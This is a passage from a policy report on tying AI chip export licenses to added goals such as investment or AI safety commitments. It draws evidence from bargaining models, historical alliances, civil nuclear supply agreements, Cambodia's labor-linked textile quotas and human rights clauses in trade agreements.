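An added goal may also delay the agreement that would bring the security terms into force. Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) models two governments that first bargain over which of two deals to adopt and then have to enforce it. Each prefers a different deal and holds out in the hope that the other will give way.

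Cooperation produces benefits of 1 a year for the two to divide. Let g be the extra yearly benefit that each would get from its own preferred deal, r the yearly rate at which both discount the future, and c₁ and c₂ their yearly costs of having no deal. If they do not settle at once, the expected delay in years is

g / (r × (1 + c₁ + c₂ − g)).

With a discount rate of 10 percent and costs of 0.5 each, the expected delay is about 1.1 years when the gap between the deals is 0.2 and about 6.7 years when it is 0.8. Halving the discount rate doubles both delays, because patient governments value a better deal more and mind waiting less. Patience can therefore make an agreement harder to reach, even though it makes one easier to enforce.

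Fearon does not study linkage, so to apply the model we have to assume that an investment pledge widens the gap between the deals the two sides want. This is plausible when they disagree about the size of the pledge. But the pledge may also increase the losses from having no deal. If those losses rise to 2 for each side, the delay with a gap of 0.8 falls to about 1.9 years. Fearon also notes that governments can usually offer compromises between two extremes. In standard models where both sides know each other's payoffs and can offer any compromise, they agree immediately. An extra issue may help by giving them more ways to compensate each other.

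Fearon finds that governments settle sooner when the gains from cooperation will be short-lived. Buyers of a chip that will soon be outdated therefore have good reason to settle quickly. Both sides have more reason to hold out for better terms when the deal is a package meant to govern relations for decades.

However, a quick agreement is not always a good sign. Fearon points out that if neither government expects the other to enforce the terms, they have no reason to bargain seriously and may sign vague commitments for political purposes. A broad chip deal reached in a few weeks could reflect either strong common interests or terms that neither side plans to enforce.

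When several countries are involved, a compulsory package can also give one of them a reason to leave. Conconi and Perroni (2002), in *Issue linkage and issue tie-in in multilateral negotiations*, distinguish linkage, in which countries may combine issues, from a tie-in, which forbids them to sign an agreement on one issue alone. Their model has three identical countries that can cooperate on trade and pollution. In one numerical case, full cooperation gives each country a payoff of 0.907. If one country leaves both agreements while the others continue, it gets 0.923, because it benefits from their efforts to cut pollution, and the other two get 0.866 each.

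Without a tie-in, if the third country left, the other two would end their pollution agreement and keep the trade one. That would raise their payoffs to 0.868 and leave the third country with 0.859, so it would not leave. Under a tie-in, the two must keep both agreements or end both. Ending both would give them only 0.863, so they keep both. The third country then gains by leaving, so the tie-in breaks an agreement that would otherwise have held.

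Chip-producing countries could weaken a pact against diversion by tying it to a shared investment program. If one country left to sell chips freely, the others might want to loosen the pact but keep the program, and the link between the two would prevent that.

Still, harm of this kind seems to be the exception. Conconi and Perroni tested 190 combinations of two parameters and found that a tie-in affected the stability of full cooperation in 37 percent of them, or about 70 cases. It broke a stable agreement in about 7 of these and stabilized an unstable one in the rest. The combinations are points on a grid, so these counts do not measure how often real negotiations would go wrong. The results depend on how countries divide the gains, and under one alternative bargaining rule the tie-in in the example has no effect. Conconi and Perroni conclude that tie-ins help most when the environmental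 stakes are small compared with those in trade. By analogy, a tie-in would be least reliable where the temptation to sell chips freely is large compared with the economic benefits of membership. The argument has little bearing on a license between one supplier and one buyer, since Conconi notes that conditionality in this sense means little between only two countries.

### One instrument and several targets

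A government may also expect too much from a single control. Tinbergen (1952), in *Interdependence and Consistency of Economic Policies*, reversed the usual economic model by taking the government's targets as given and solving for the settings of its instruments. As Acocella and colleagues state the resulting rule, a government can reach its fixed targets if it has as many independent instruments as independent targets.

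Suppose that every 10,000 chips licensed to a country bring $1 billion in investment, and that smugglers divert 100 of them. A government that wants $5 billion has to license 50,000 chips. If it also wants to limit diversion to 300 chips, it can license only 30,000, so no quota meets both targets. Hiring inspectors adds a second instrument. If they cut diversion to 60 chips in every 10,000, the government can license 50,000 chips and meet both targets. A separate cap on servers would not help, because it limits the same chips as the quota.

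A real license has many instruments, including its quota, inspections, list of approved customers and length. Under the Tinbergen rule, added goals are therefore a problem only when officials add a target without adding an instrument, for example by raising the quota to attract investment while keeping the same inspectors. In that case, Theil's approach would still find the best compromise between the two targets, but the compromise would give up some security for investment, as the average score does.

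The rule also assumes that the policy does not change the behavior of the people it affects, an assumption the economist Robert Lucas criticized in 1976. The diversion rate in the example might rise from 100 once the buyer realized that officials needed its investment.

### Goals that win domestic support

Supporters of linkage can accept these points and still object that a strict security rule is of little use if it lasts only months, as the AI Diffusion Rule did. Export controls impose visible costs on chip companies, while their benefits are widely spread and hard to see. Added goals could bring in farmers, builders or unions who would defend the policy when a new administration reviews it. On this view, weakening the controls somewhat is acceptable if it keeps them in place.

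Lee tests part of this argument with data on how 32 environmental groups responded to ten US trade negotiations between 2002 and 2023. US negotiators had added environmental terms partly to win the support of such groups, but only some gave it. Lee argues that groups support linkage when they believe they can get the added terms enforced, and that ties to international organizations help because these organizations collect evidence and pressure governments. The Environmental Investigation Agency had many such ties and backed linkage. The Sierra Club, which worked more closely with American unions, remained skeptical and sought import duties on products that benefited from illegal logging.

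The statistical results are consistent with this, but the effect is small for most groups. With other factors held at their averages, the predicted probability that a group takes a supportive position is 5.7 percent with no ties and about 7 percent with five, the average number. It reaches 50.5 percent only at 55 ties, the maximum in the data. Support is also more likely when environmental terms are more enforceable. The evidence that ties reduce opposition is weaker, because the relationship changes direction when Lee leaves out the Sierra Club.

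Lee measures what groups said during negotiations, so the study does not show whether linkage made the policies last. It does suggest that adding a popular goal will not automatically win over the people who care about that goal. They may want proof that the government will enforce the terms.

Lee expects this to matter less for politically powerful groups, such as large companies that donate to campaigns, because they can press for enforcement themselves. Many beneficiaries of a chip deal would be powerful groups like these. Chip exporters and firms waiting for foreign investment might defend the licensing policy through a change of government, but then oppose suspending a buyer that broke the security terms. Their support would make the policy more durable but its penalties less credible. Groups that gain from enforcement, such as cloud companies that lose customers to operators who ignore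 the rules, would be more helpful allies.

### Signs of each effect

Several of these effects could occur in the same deal, but each should leave different evidence. For example, we can't infer from a weak penalty after a breach whether the original scoring was too generous.

| Possible effect | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Less will to punish | Officials postpone a case or soften a finding when an investment payment is due | Officials suspend a major investor and accept the loss |
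| Investment offsets weak security | Large investors get licenses with safeguards that officials rejected in other applicants | Every successful applicant meets the same security minimum |
| Effort moves to measurable goals | Construction stays on schedule while customer checks and inspections fall behind | Security staffing and test results hold up as construction grows |
| Longer bargaining | The two sides settle the security terms early but keep negotiating over investment | Security is the last issue in dispute |
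| Compulsory package blocks agreement | Countries reject the package but would sign its security terms alone | The same countries also reject a security-only agreement |
| Too few instruments | Officials raise quotas to meet an investment target without adding inspections, and diversion rises | Officials tighten inspections as they raise quotas, and diversion stays level |
| Stronger domestic support | Groups that gain from the added goal defend the security terms when a new government reviews them | The same groups lobby to weaken the terms or prevent suspensions |

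## Security agreements with economic terms: alliances and nuclear supply

Most chip deals are too recent to show whether an added goal helped or harmed security, but alliances and nuclear supply agreements have longer records. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, European governments sometimes offered trade concessions to win military allies. Those alliances provide evidence on whether economic terms help governments reach and keep a security agreement. Since the 1950s, nuclear suppliers have sold reactors to buyers who promise not to use them for weapons. Those sales show what can happen when the supplier of a technology with civil and military uses also wants other things from the buyer.

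### Trade offers in alliance talks

Treaty collections contain only successful negotiations, so a researcher who looked for trade offers only in signed alliances would find that every offer had worked. Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, therefore compiled a list of failed alliance talks and combined it with an existing database of alliance treaties.

*Issue linkage and international cooperation* (Poast, 2013) examines 308 alliance negotiations between 1815 and 1945 that involved at least one European power. Of these, 181 produced an alliance and 127 did not. Only 20 included an economic offer, 12 of trade and 8 of aid. The political scientist Paul Poast identified failed negotiations, and any offers of trade or aid made along the way, from published diplomatic histories by scholars such as A. J. P. Taylor, because foreign ministry archives would have taken too long to search.

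Researchers in this field usually compare pairs of countries. A single negotiation among five governments would then count as ten pairs, all with the same outcome. Pairs can also hide the cause of an alliance. Belgium and Turkey are allies because both joined NATO alongside the United States, and little about the two countries themselves would explain their alliance. Poast instead counts each negotiation once, however many states took part, and calls this unit a k-ad, where k is the number of states.

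Poast used nearest-neighbor matching, which pairs each negotiation that included a trade offer with a similar one that did not. The matching characteristics include the size of the smallest army, the number of participants, whether they shared borders, whether a major crisis was near and whether the same group had negotiated before. The estimated effect is the difference in success rates between the negotiations with an offer and their matches.

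From 1860 to 1945, trade offers raised the chance of agreement by 36 percentage points. But historians may have overlooked offers made in talks that failed, which would make offers look more successful than they were. Suppose the histories mention ten offers and eight led to an alliance, a success rate of 80 percent. If five more offers in failed talks went unrecorded, the true rate is 8 out of 15, or 53 percent. Poast calculated that, under modest assumptions about such gaps, the effect is at most 23 points. The estimate also rests on fewer than 12 trade offers, since some of the 12 came before 1860, so a few misclassified cases could change the result.

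For 1815 to 1859, Poast found no benefit from trade offers. The estimate was negative, with offers reducing the chance of agreement by 51 points, though Poast urges great caution because the sample is so small. Poast's preferred explanation is that governments did not yet value what was on offer. Free trade became an accepted tool of European diplomacy only with the Cobden-Chevalier treaty between Britain and France in 1860. Before that, many foreigners saw it as a British scheme. Richard Cobden, who campaigned for free trade in Britain, recalled that promoting it abroad had only helped its opponents there.

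One early case suggests that an offer's success also depends on which side makes the concession. In 1816 Spain wanted British help against rebels in its colonies, but it refused Britain's demand that it open those colonies to trade in return. Poast counts this as a trade offer, although Spain would have made the concession. An American promise of lower tariffs in a chip deal would resemble the offers that worked after 1860, because the buyer gains from it. A demand that the buyer invest in American factories looks more like the British demand of 1816.

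Offers were also rare in both periods. The political scientist James Morrow has argued that a government may take such an offer as a sign of weakness and hold out for more, which would discourage other governments from making one. Poast adds that trade terms may be unpopular at home and that officials have to administer them.

### Whether trade terms made allies more reliable

Because signing an alliance is easier than fighting for an ally, a promise of protection may not be credible. *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?* (Poast 2013) tests whether trade terms made alliances more credible by studying buffer states, which lie between two rivals that are at war or have recently fought. Poland between the world wars is a well-known example. Each rival fears that the other will seize the buffer first, so invasion is likely and other countries hesitate to promise protection.

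Poast compared buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions with those in other alliances or none. The states with trade provisions suffered fewer invasions and occupations, fewer attacks by third parties and fewer opportunistic violations by their allies. This fits the repeated-game argument, since an ally that abandoned the buffer state would lose the trade benefits as well. Potential attackers may also have taken the ally's promise more seriously.

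Poast argues that if linkage works for buffer states, it should work almost anywhere. His argument is less convincing for chips, because a breach is much harder to detect than an ally's failure to help during an invasion.

Both of Poast's results may also overstate the effect of linkage. Governments may have offered trade only when they were already close to an agreement, and an ally that intended to defend a buffer state may have been more willing to trade with it. Matching corrects only for differences that the researcher has measured, and the matching variables did not include whether the parties had compatible war plans, meaning that they agreed on whom to fight and how. Poast's later book, *Arguing About Alliances*, finds that talks mostly succeed when the parties have such plans. If governments with compatible plans were also more likely to discuss trade, some of the effect attributed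 to trade was due to the plans.

Poast's sample leaves out governments that never negotiated. In *Roundtable XII-7*, a discussion of the book (Fuhrmann, Kim and colleagues, 2021), Scott Wolford notes that states choose whom to negotiate with based on what they already know, such as a partner's reliability. Poast's findings therefore apply to governments that already wanted an alliance, and less to a buyer that wants chips and merely tolerates the security terms. Another contributor, Tongfi Kim, observes that a government desperate for an alliance may pretend to share its partner's plans. A buyer desperate for chips has the same reason to exaggerate its commitment to security.

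Kim also warns against applying results from before 1945 to the present, since many later alliances join a strong state to a much weaker one. One encouraging later case is defense reform in Bosnia and Herzegovina after the 1995 Dayton peace agreement, which Margulies and Metz (2024) studied through interviews in *Issue linkage in security assistance*. The United States offered the country a place in NATO's Partnership for Peace if it integrated its formerly warring armies. Margulies and Metz argue that such an offer works when the link is explicit and the recipient values the reward more than what it gives up by reforming. The country also had to reform before it received the reward, whereas a chip buyer usually receives its chips first and has to keep its promises afterward.

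### The nuclear bargain

Civil nuclear supply is the closest precedent for selling a dual-use technology under conditions. Reactors produce electricity, but the knowledge and some of the equipment behind them can help a country make a bomb. The two processes that matter most are enrichment and reprocessing. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, to a few percent for most reactors or to about 90 percent for weapons. Reprocessing separates plutonium from used fuel.

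Under Article II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Article III requires them to accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nobody has diverted nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognizes their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for it. The treaty does not mention enrichment or reprocessing, so governments still disagree about whether Article IV covers them.

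American suppliers face a second set of conditions under Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act, which requires a formal agreement with a country before companies can export reactors or fuel to it. In a "123 agreement," the partner promises not to use American supplies for explosives, and to get US consent before passing them on or enriching or reprocessing American material. If the partner tests a nuclear device or ends its IAEA safeguards, the United States can stop exports and demand the return of what it has sent. Congress can block an agreement during a review period.

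These conditions all concern the technology being sold, so in this report's terms they are security terms. Suppliers pursue added goals when they choose whom to supply. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann tested competing explanations for that choice on more than 2,000 bilateral civil nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He expected suppliers to favor allies, enemies of their enemies, and fellow democracies. The data strongly supported this and gave very little support to the view that suppliers chose partners according to nonproliferation norms.

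India's case shows how such goals can affect a penalty. Canada supplied India with a research reactor in the 1950s and the United States supplied heavy water for it, both on the understanding that India would use them peacefully. India used plutonium from the reactor in its 1974 nuclear test. Canada ended its cooperation, and Congress tightened the export law in 1978. But in 2008 the United States reopened civil nuclear trade with India because it wanted a strategic partner, although India had still not joined the NPT or accepted inspections at all its facilities. The suppliers punished the breach for decades, then lifted the penalty without the concession the law was meant to secure.

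### Did civil assistance spread weapons?

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) found that countries that received civil nuclear assistance were more likely to seek weapons than similar countries that did not, which suggests that conditions on supply did not work well. The study related more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements to later decisions to start a weapons program and to success in building a bomb. Assistance raised the likelihood of both, especially for countries that faced security threats. Even help that seemed harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a power reactor, had this effect. Fuhrmann argues that this is because civil assistance makes a weapons program cheaper and gives leaders more confidence that it will succeed.

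The article drew several responses, including those in Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010), *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. Any study of this kind faces an obvious difficulty, because a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to ask for civil help. For example, if ten of 100 countries secretly want weapons, all ten might sign civil agreements, along with 40 of the others, and five of the ten might later start a weapons program. One in ten of the countries with agreements would then have a program, compared with none of the rest, even if the assistance made no difference. Statistical controls for security threats reduce this problem, but they cannot measure secret intentions. Only ten countries have ever built a bomb, so the results on acquisition also depend heavily on a few cases.

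Researchers also disagree about which kind of nuclear help raises the risk of proliferation. As Gartzke and Kroenig (2014) summarize the debate, Fuhrmann attributes the risk to peaceful cooperation agreements, while Matthew Kroenig attributes it to transfers of sensitive technology, including enrichment plants, weapons designs and bomb-grade material. If Kroenig is right, a supplier can sell ordinary reactors fairly safely if it withholds these items, whereas Fuhrmann's view implies that even a careful sale adds some risk.

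The political scientist Nicholas Miller made the most direct challenge to the wider claim in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He accepts that an energy program makes a country more capable of building weapons, but argues that it also has political effects that make proliferation less likely. Foreign governments watch a country with a nuclear energy program more closely, so they are more likely to detect a secret weapons effort. Sanctions also harm such a country more, because it may depend on foreign fuel, parts and expertise.

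Miller's second mechanism is close to slack enforcement power, since the energy program gives the buyer something more to lose. Fuhrmann's and Miller's findings may be easier to reconcile than they first appear, because Fuhrmann counts agreements and Miller studies energy programs. A country that receives training and a small research reactor learns a great deal but hardly depends on its supplier, whereas one that gets a fifth of its electricity from imported fuel depends on its supplier every year. By analogy, a single large delivery of chips would add to what a buyer can do without giving it much reason to comply, while a long series of smaller deliveries would also give it that reason.

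### The UAE and Saudi Arabia

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia offer an unusually close comparison. Both signed preliminary nuclear memoranda with the United States in spring 2008 and said then that they intended to buy fuel abroad instead of making it.

The UAE made this intention binding in its 123 agreement, in force since December 2009, which forbids enrichment and reprocessing anywhere on UAE territory, including with material from other suppliers. The United States can end cooperation if the UAE breaks this promise. The UAE also accepted the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors more information and wider access, including to undeclared sites. Also in December 2009, the UAE chose a South Korean consortium to build four reactors, the last of which began commercial operation in 2024.

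American officials called this the "gold standard." Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* describes an agreement with Taiwan as the second to meet it. But the State Department soon distanced itself from the term, and Under Secretary of State Rose Gottemoeller said publicly that she disliked it because it implied that other agreements were inadequate. The 2014 agreement with Vietnam contained no binding renunciation.

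Formal talks between the United States and Saudi Arabia on civil nuclear cooperation began in 2012. Saudi Arabia, which has its own uranium deposits, refused to permanently give up enrichment. In 2018 Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, Saudi Arabia would follow as soon as possible. By 2023 the Biden administration had made civil nuclear cooperation part of a much larger proposal, in which the United States would provide a defense commitment and Saudi Arabia would establish relations with Israel. The war that began in Gaza that October stalled the proposal.

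Reuters reported in May 2025 that the Trump administration had then separated the nuclear talks from relations with Israel. The talks still proceeded alongside other deals. When the Saudi crown prince visited Washington in November 2025, the two governments declared their nuclear negotiations complete and signed a defense agreement and a memorandum on AI. Chip licenses for the Gulf were under discussion in the same period.

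The declaration was not a 123 agreement, which still had to go to Congress. In February 2026 news agencies described a report on the planned terms that the administration had sent to congressional committees. The terms included a bilateral safeguards agreement but did not require Saudi Arabia to adopt the Additional Protocol. Some arms control experts also read the report as leaving room for enrichment under additional safeguards. Those terms would be less strict than the ones the UAE accepted.

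The Saudi refusal came before the 2023 package, so the package cannot have caused it, even though the case looks like dilution, with more goals, a longer negotiation and weaker security terms. Saudi Arabia's rivalry with Iran gave it a stronger motive to keep the option to enrich, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which accepted limited Iranian enrichment, made it harder to ask Saudi Arabia to give up enrichment entirely. Other suppliers, including China and Russia, were also willing to build Saudi reactors. The UAE had announced that it would not enrich before it signed anything binding, so the United States may have recorded a choice that the UAE had already made.

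The added goals probably affected Washington more than Riyadh, because an administration that wanted a defense partnership and an agreement with Israel had more to lose by walking away over inspections. But the sequence of events alone is not enough to show that American negotiators gave up the Additional Protocol to secure another part of the package.

A concession to one buyer can also spread to others. The UAE agreement entitles the Emirates to seek renegotiation if the United States grants another country in the Middle East more favorable nuclear terms. Chip buyers could demand the same protection. A supplier that relaxed its security terms for one large investor would then find it hard to keep them strict for other buyers.

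### Trading chips for AI safety commitments

Some proposals apply the nuclear bargain directly to chips, with AI safety as the added goal. That goal is closer to the security purpose than investment or crop sales are, but it is separate, because a country could protect every chip from diversion and still let its own companies train dangerous models on them.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modeled on Article III of the NPT. Countries would regulate the training of the most powerful AI models at home, following standards set by a new International AI Agency. Chip-producing countries would export large quantities of advanced chips only to countries whose compliance the agency had confirmed through monitoring. Cullen O'Keefe's 2024 essay *Chips for Peace* takes its name from Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American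 program that offered other countries civil nuclear help. Under the essay's proposal, member countries would regulate advanced AI, share its benefits with other countries, and use controls on chips and cloud computing to stop nonmembers from undercutting them.

| Arrangement | What the recipient gives | What suppliers give | What they withhold after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| US 123 agreement | Inspections, peaceful use, and US consent before it enriches or reprocesses American material | Reactors, fuel and parts | Further supply, with a right to demand the return of earlier supplies |
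| Secure Chips Agreement | Domestic rules on advanced AI, chip tracking and monitoring | Large quantities of advanced chips | New chips until the country complies again |
| Chips for Peace | Domestic rules on advanced AI and support for common export controls | A share in the benefits of safe AI | AI hardware and cloud computing |

Belfield would build the agreement in stages. Producers and the largest buyers would first record the owner of each advanced chip in a register, and auditors would then check random samples against it. Chips made later could confirm their location by how long they take to answer a signal. They could also require a regularly renewed digital certificate to keep working, which would let suppliers disable chips they had already delivered. Suppliers would refuse chips to countries outside the safety regime only in the last stage.

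In one respect, chip supply is easier to control than nuclear supply. According to Belfield, each dual-use good controlled by the main nuclear export group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three. A handful of allied governments could therefore withhold chips effectively.

The nuclear comparison fails at a more basic point, because a data center has no separate part that a buyer could renounce. An ordinary power reactor cannot make bomb material without a separate enrichment or reprocessing plant. The UAE could renounce those plants and still generate electricity, and inspectors know what such a plant looks like. In a data center, the same chips can serve hospitals one week and train a dangerous model the next. The closest equivalent to renouncing those plants might be accepting chips with restricted connections between them. Belfield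 notes that such limits would make it hard to combine chips into the large clusters that advanced training needs, and could allow exports to countries that would not get unrestricted chips.

A breach is also harder to define for AI than for nuclear material. The IAEA uses 8 kilograms of plutonium as the approximate amount from which a country could make one bomb. Most AI proposals instead set a limit on the number of operations used to train a model. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) found suggested limits from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Any limit would need frequent revision as training methods improved. Testing the finished model would not settle the matter either, because such tests cannot certify a system as safe, according to the UK's AI Security Institute, which the paper cites. A supplier that suspended a country's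 chip supply over a disputed test result would have a much weaker case than one that had found plutonium missing.

Cutting off supply would also repair less of the damage than it can in the nuclear case. Inspectors can sometimes recover or seal diverted nuclear material, but a country that has trained a forbidden model can copy it and keep it after losing its chips. Existing chips also keep working without new deliveries, unless suppliers can disable them remotely. Threatening to withhold the next generation of chips is therefore most useful before a country trains such a model, so early detection matters more than it does for nuclear material. Organizing it may take a long time. Belfield points out that the IAEA's model agreement on inspections came thirteen years after the agency's founding.

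The NPT offered countries without nuclear weapons both a recognized right to peaceful nuclear energy and a commitment by the nuclear powers, in Article VI, to negotiate toward disarmament. Many governments still consider the treaty unfair because those powers kept their weapons. Belfield expects similar complaints about a Secure Chips Agreement, particularly from large importers such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The proposal is more equal than the NPT in one way, since countries that supply chips would have to follow the same safety rules as those that buy them. But the penalty for breaking those rules would not fall equally on all of them, because punishing the United States would require Taiwan and the Netherlands to refuse chips and chipmaking machines to a country they both rely on for defense.

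## Measured effects of conditions in trade agreements and IMF loans

Alliances and nuclear sales have long histories but offer few cases to study. Governments have signed hundreds of trade agreements, many with conditions on labor, human rights or the environment. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, has attached tens of thousands of conditions to its loans. With so many cases, researchers can compare agreements that contain a condition with similar ones that do not.

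For chips, it matters both whether a condition achieved its own goal and whether it harmed the main purpose of the agreement. Most researchers have measured only whether the condition achieved its goal. By the criteria in many of their studies, a labor clause that raised wages would count as a success even if it also halved trade.

### Larger quotas for better factories in Cambodia

Cambodia exported almost no clothing in 1994 and nearly half a billion dollars' worth in 1998. That year, American manufacturers asked for limits on clothing imports from Cambodia, and American labor groups petitioned their government over abuses in Cambodian factories. Negotiators dealt with both demands in one textile agreement that took effect in January 1999. It capped Cambodian exports to the United States in the twelve largest categories of clothing, but allowed the caps to rise if working conditions improved.

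The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labor standards, inspected the factories. As the ILO's *First Synthesis Report on the Working Conditions Situation in Cambodia's Garment Sector* (2001) explains, the quotas could grow by an extra 14 percent a year. By each December 1, US officials had to decide whether factories "substantially" complied with Cambodian labor law and international standards. The formula was

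quota for the year = basic quota × (1 + bonus).

A 9 percent bonus on a basic quota of a million shirts, for example, would let Cambodia sell 90,000 more. US officials chose the size of the bonus, so they could reward partial progress. *Combining Global and Local Forces* (Polaski 2005) reports bonuses of 9 percent for each year from 2000 to 2002, 12 percent for 2003 and 18 percent for 2004. The 2004 bonus exceeded the original ceiling, but the two governments had extended the agreement by then.

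They met twice a year to set goals that Cambodia could reach within six to twelve months. The goals concerned specific factories or gaps in the law, such as the lack of a procedure for recognizing unions. One result was an arbitration council, which heard 28 cases in its first ten months and resolved 85 percent of the disputes.

Neither government wanted to rely on Cambodia's own inspectors. Civil servants earned an average of $28 a month, less than the $45 minimum wage in the garment factories, and inspectors often took bribes. The ILO, which had never inspected factories before, trained eight local monitors. They worked through a list of 156 questions, interviewed workers both inside and outside the factory, and could arrive unannounced. The ILO's first report on each group of factories gave only combined results. After a second visit, it published the factories' names and the problems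 each had failed to correct.

The original design had two flaws. First, the bonus went to the whole country, but factories could choose whether to accept inspections, so a factory could stay out and still benefit from improvements that others paid for. The Cambodian government corrected this in 2001 by reserving export quotas for factories that registered with the ILO. Second, US officials awarded two bonuses without any ILO data before the monitors made their first visits in June 2001.

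Polaski's figures for the 121 factories that the ILO had visited twice show uneven progress:

| Issue | No problems on first visit | Corrected all problems | Corrected some | Corrected none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 8 | 27 | 79 | 7 |
| Working hours | 21 | 31 | 26 | 43 |
| Health and safety | 0 | 0 | 117 | 4 |
| Union rights | 2 | 22 | 67 | 30 |

Nearly every factory made some correction on wages and safety, but more than a third corrected nothing on working hours and a quarter corrected nothing on union rights. Polaski had led the US delegation in the talks with Cambodia and was not a neutral observer. The data also lacked a comparison group of uninspected factories, so some of the improvement might have happened without inspections. However, the same ILO data includes the failures, which makes it less likely that the inspectors simply approved every factory.

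Whether the condition harmed the main purpose depends on whose purpose we consider. Cambodia wanted to increase exports, and employment in the industry rose from about 80,000 in 1998 to 220,000 at the end of 2004. American manufacturers wanted to limit imports, and every bonus raised the limit. Polaski values the 2002 bonus at $56.4 million, 9 percent of that year's $627 million in exports under quota, but if the $627 million already included the bonus, the correct figure is about $52 million. By comparison, the budget for the first three years of inspections was $1.4 million.

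This is the closest match to chip licensing, because the US government controlled access by quantity and adjusted it every year. It also shows a drawback of rewarding an added goal with quantity. A chip supplier that rewards investment with a larger quota gives up more control as the reward grows. If it rewards clean audits, the buyer gets more chips only after the supplier has learned where the earlier ones are.

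The worldwide system of clothing quotas and the bonus both ended on January 1, 2005, but Cambodia's government and manufacturers had asked the ILO to continue its inspections and helped pay for them. A World Bank survey found that foreign buyers planned to maintain or increase their orders, according to the Phnom Penh Post's *Safeguarding the Cambodian dream*. The Carnegie Endowment (2006), a US think tank, reported that labor conditions, exports and jobs were still improving.

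Polaski's explanation is that clothing brands valued the inspections as protection for their reputations. Nike had left Cambodia after a television report about child labor and returned once the ILO had published its findings. Polaski also points out that clothing exports outside the quotas, which the bonus could not have helped, quadrupled between 1999 and 2002, while exports under quota grew by 45 percent. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because uncapped exports can be expected to grow faster than capped ones.

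Later evidence suggests that publicity helped. The ILO stopped naming individual factories in its public reports in 2006 and resumed in 2014, and the economist Raymond Robertson found that compliance improved after it resumed. Clothing brands wanted factories that obeyed the rules, but a chip agreement could not count on the same help from customers, because a barred company that rents chips in secret wants an operator that will break the rules. If the supplier gave up its control over licenses, the pressure to comply would probably fade.

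### Do enforceable human rights clauses work?

Cambodia is a single case, but a statistical study can show whether similar conditions work more widely. *Trading Human Rights* (Hafner-Burton, 2005) covers 177 countries from 1972 to 2002. It distinguishes "hard" clauses, which allow a partner to withdraw trade benefits over human rights violations, from "soft" ones, which state principles without tying benefits to them. It measures repression on a five-level scale based on Amnesty International's reports of killings, torture and detention. The model estimates how likely a country is to move between levels from one year to the next, taking into account its wealth, trade, population density and form of government.

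Membership in an agreement with a hard clause was associated with less repression. A government at the second-worst level of repression had a 51 percent chance of improving within a year if it belonged to such an agreement, compared with 44 percent if it did not. Most of those that improved moved up only one level.

Hafner-Burton's results do not establish her conclusion that clauses need enforcement to work, because the estimated effects of hard and soft clauses were almost the same size. The estimate was −0.255 for hard clauses and −0.265 for soft ones, where a negative number means less repression. Only the estimate for hard clauses was statistically distinguishable from zero, because the one for soft clauses was less precise.

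The study's cases also show that partners enforce selectively. The United States gave Côte d'Ivoire trade benefits after it took modest steps on workers' rights, despite serious violations of civil and political rights. Hafner-Burton cites China and Russia as cases where the partner lacked the political resolve to apply pressure.

### Countries may sign what they already meant to do

The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom raised a more basic objection in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They argued that governments mostly comply with treaties because they sign treaties that require little of them. They measured an agreement's depth by how far it requires a government to depart from what it would have done without it. Shallow agreements need little enforcement, so a high rate of compliance is weak evidence that governments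 would comply with a demanding agreement.

A data center operator that already screens its remote customers loses nothing by promising to do so. If only such operators accept a screening condition, nearly all will comply, but the condition will not have changed their behavior.

*The impact of preferential trade agreements on governmental repression revisited* (Spilker and Böhmelt, 2013) tested this objection on human rights clauses, using 249 trade agreements and data on 174 countries from 1977 to 2009. With methods like Hafner-Burton's, it also found less repression under hard clauses. It then matched countries that had a hard clause with countries that had none but were similar in their levels of democracy and trade and in the human rights treaties they had ratified. The estimated effect shrank from −0.318 to −0.058 and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

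This weakens the case for the clauses but does not prove that they have no effect. The matched estimate is so uncertain that its margin of error includes Hafner-Burton's original result. One of Spilker and Böhmelt's examples is also doubtful. They say that the European Union's agreement with Egypt had no human rights clause because Egypt would not have complied with one. But Hafner-Burton cites the Euro-Mediterranean association agreements, which include Egypt's, as examples of hard clauses.

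Matching can also remove a real effect, because a country may reform in order to qualify for an agreement. *Ex Ante Due Diligence* (Kim, 2012) found that US trade partners between 1982 and 2005 were significantly more likely to strengthen labor protection before signing a trade agreement with the United States. The pattern was especially clear before the Trade Act of 2002, which made labor rights an explicit part of US trade policy. Similarly, if a country ratifies the treaty against torture to win a trade deal, a study that matches countries by the treaties they have ratified would count the ratification as something the country would have done anyway.

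For chip licensing, Kim's finding suggests that a supplier has the most influence before it approves the first shipment. But this timing may depend on the partner's methods. In a 2014 study of EU trade agreements, the political scientists Evgeny Postnikov and Ida Bastiaens found that labor standards improved after signing. EU agreements relied more on cooperation and institutional support than American ones, which relied more on economic incentives and sanctions.

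It can also be hard to tell which concession earned the reward. In 1999 President Clinton announced that the United States would grant trade benefits to Mauritania, whose human rights record had improved. But according to ECDPM's *Trade and Development Agreements for Human Rights?*, Mauritania had also recognized Israel and broken off relations with Iraq. Another government could not have told whether human rights reforms alone would have been enough. Chip buyers would face the same uncertainty if Washington approved a license after receiving both better audits and a large investment.

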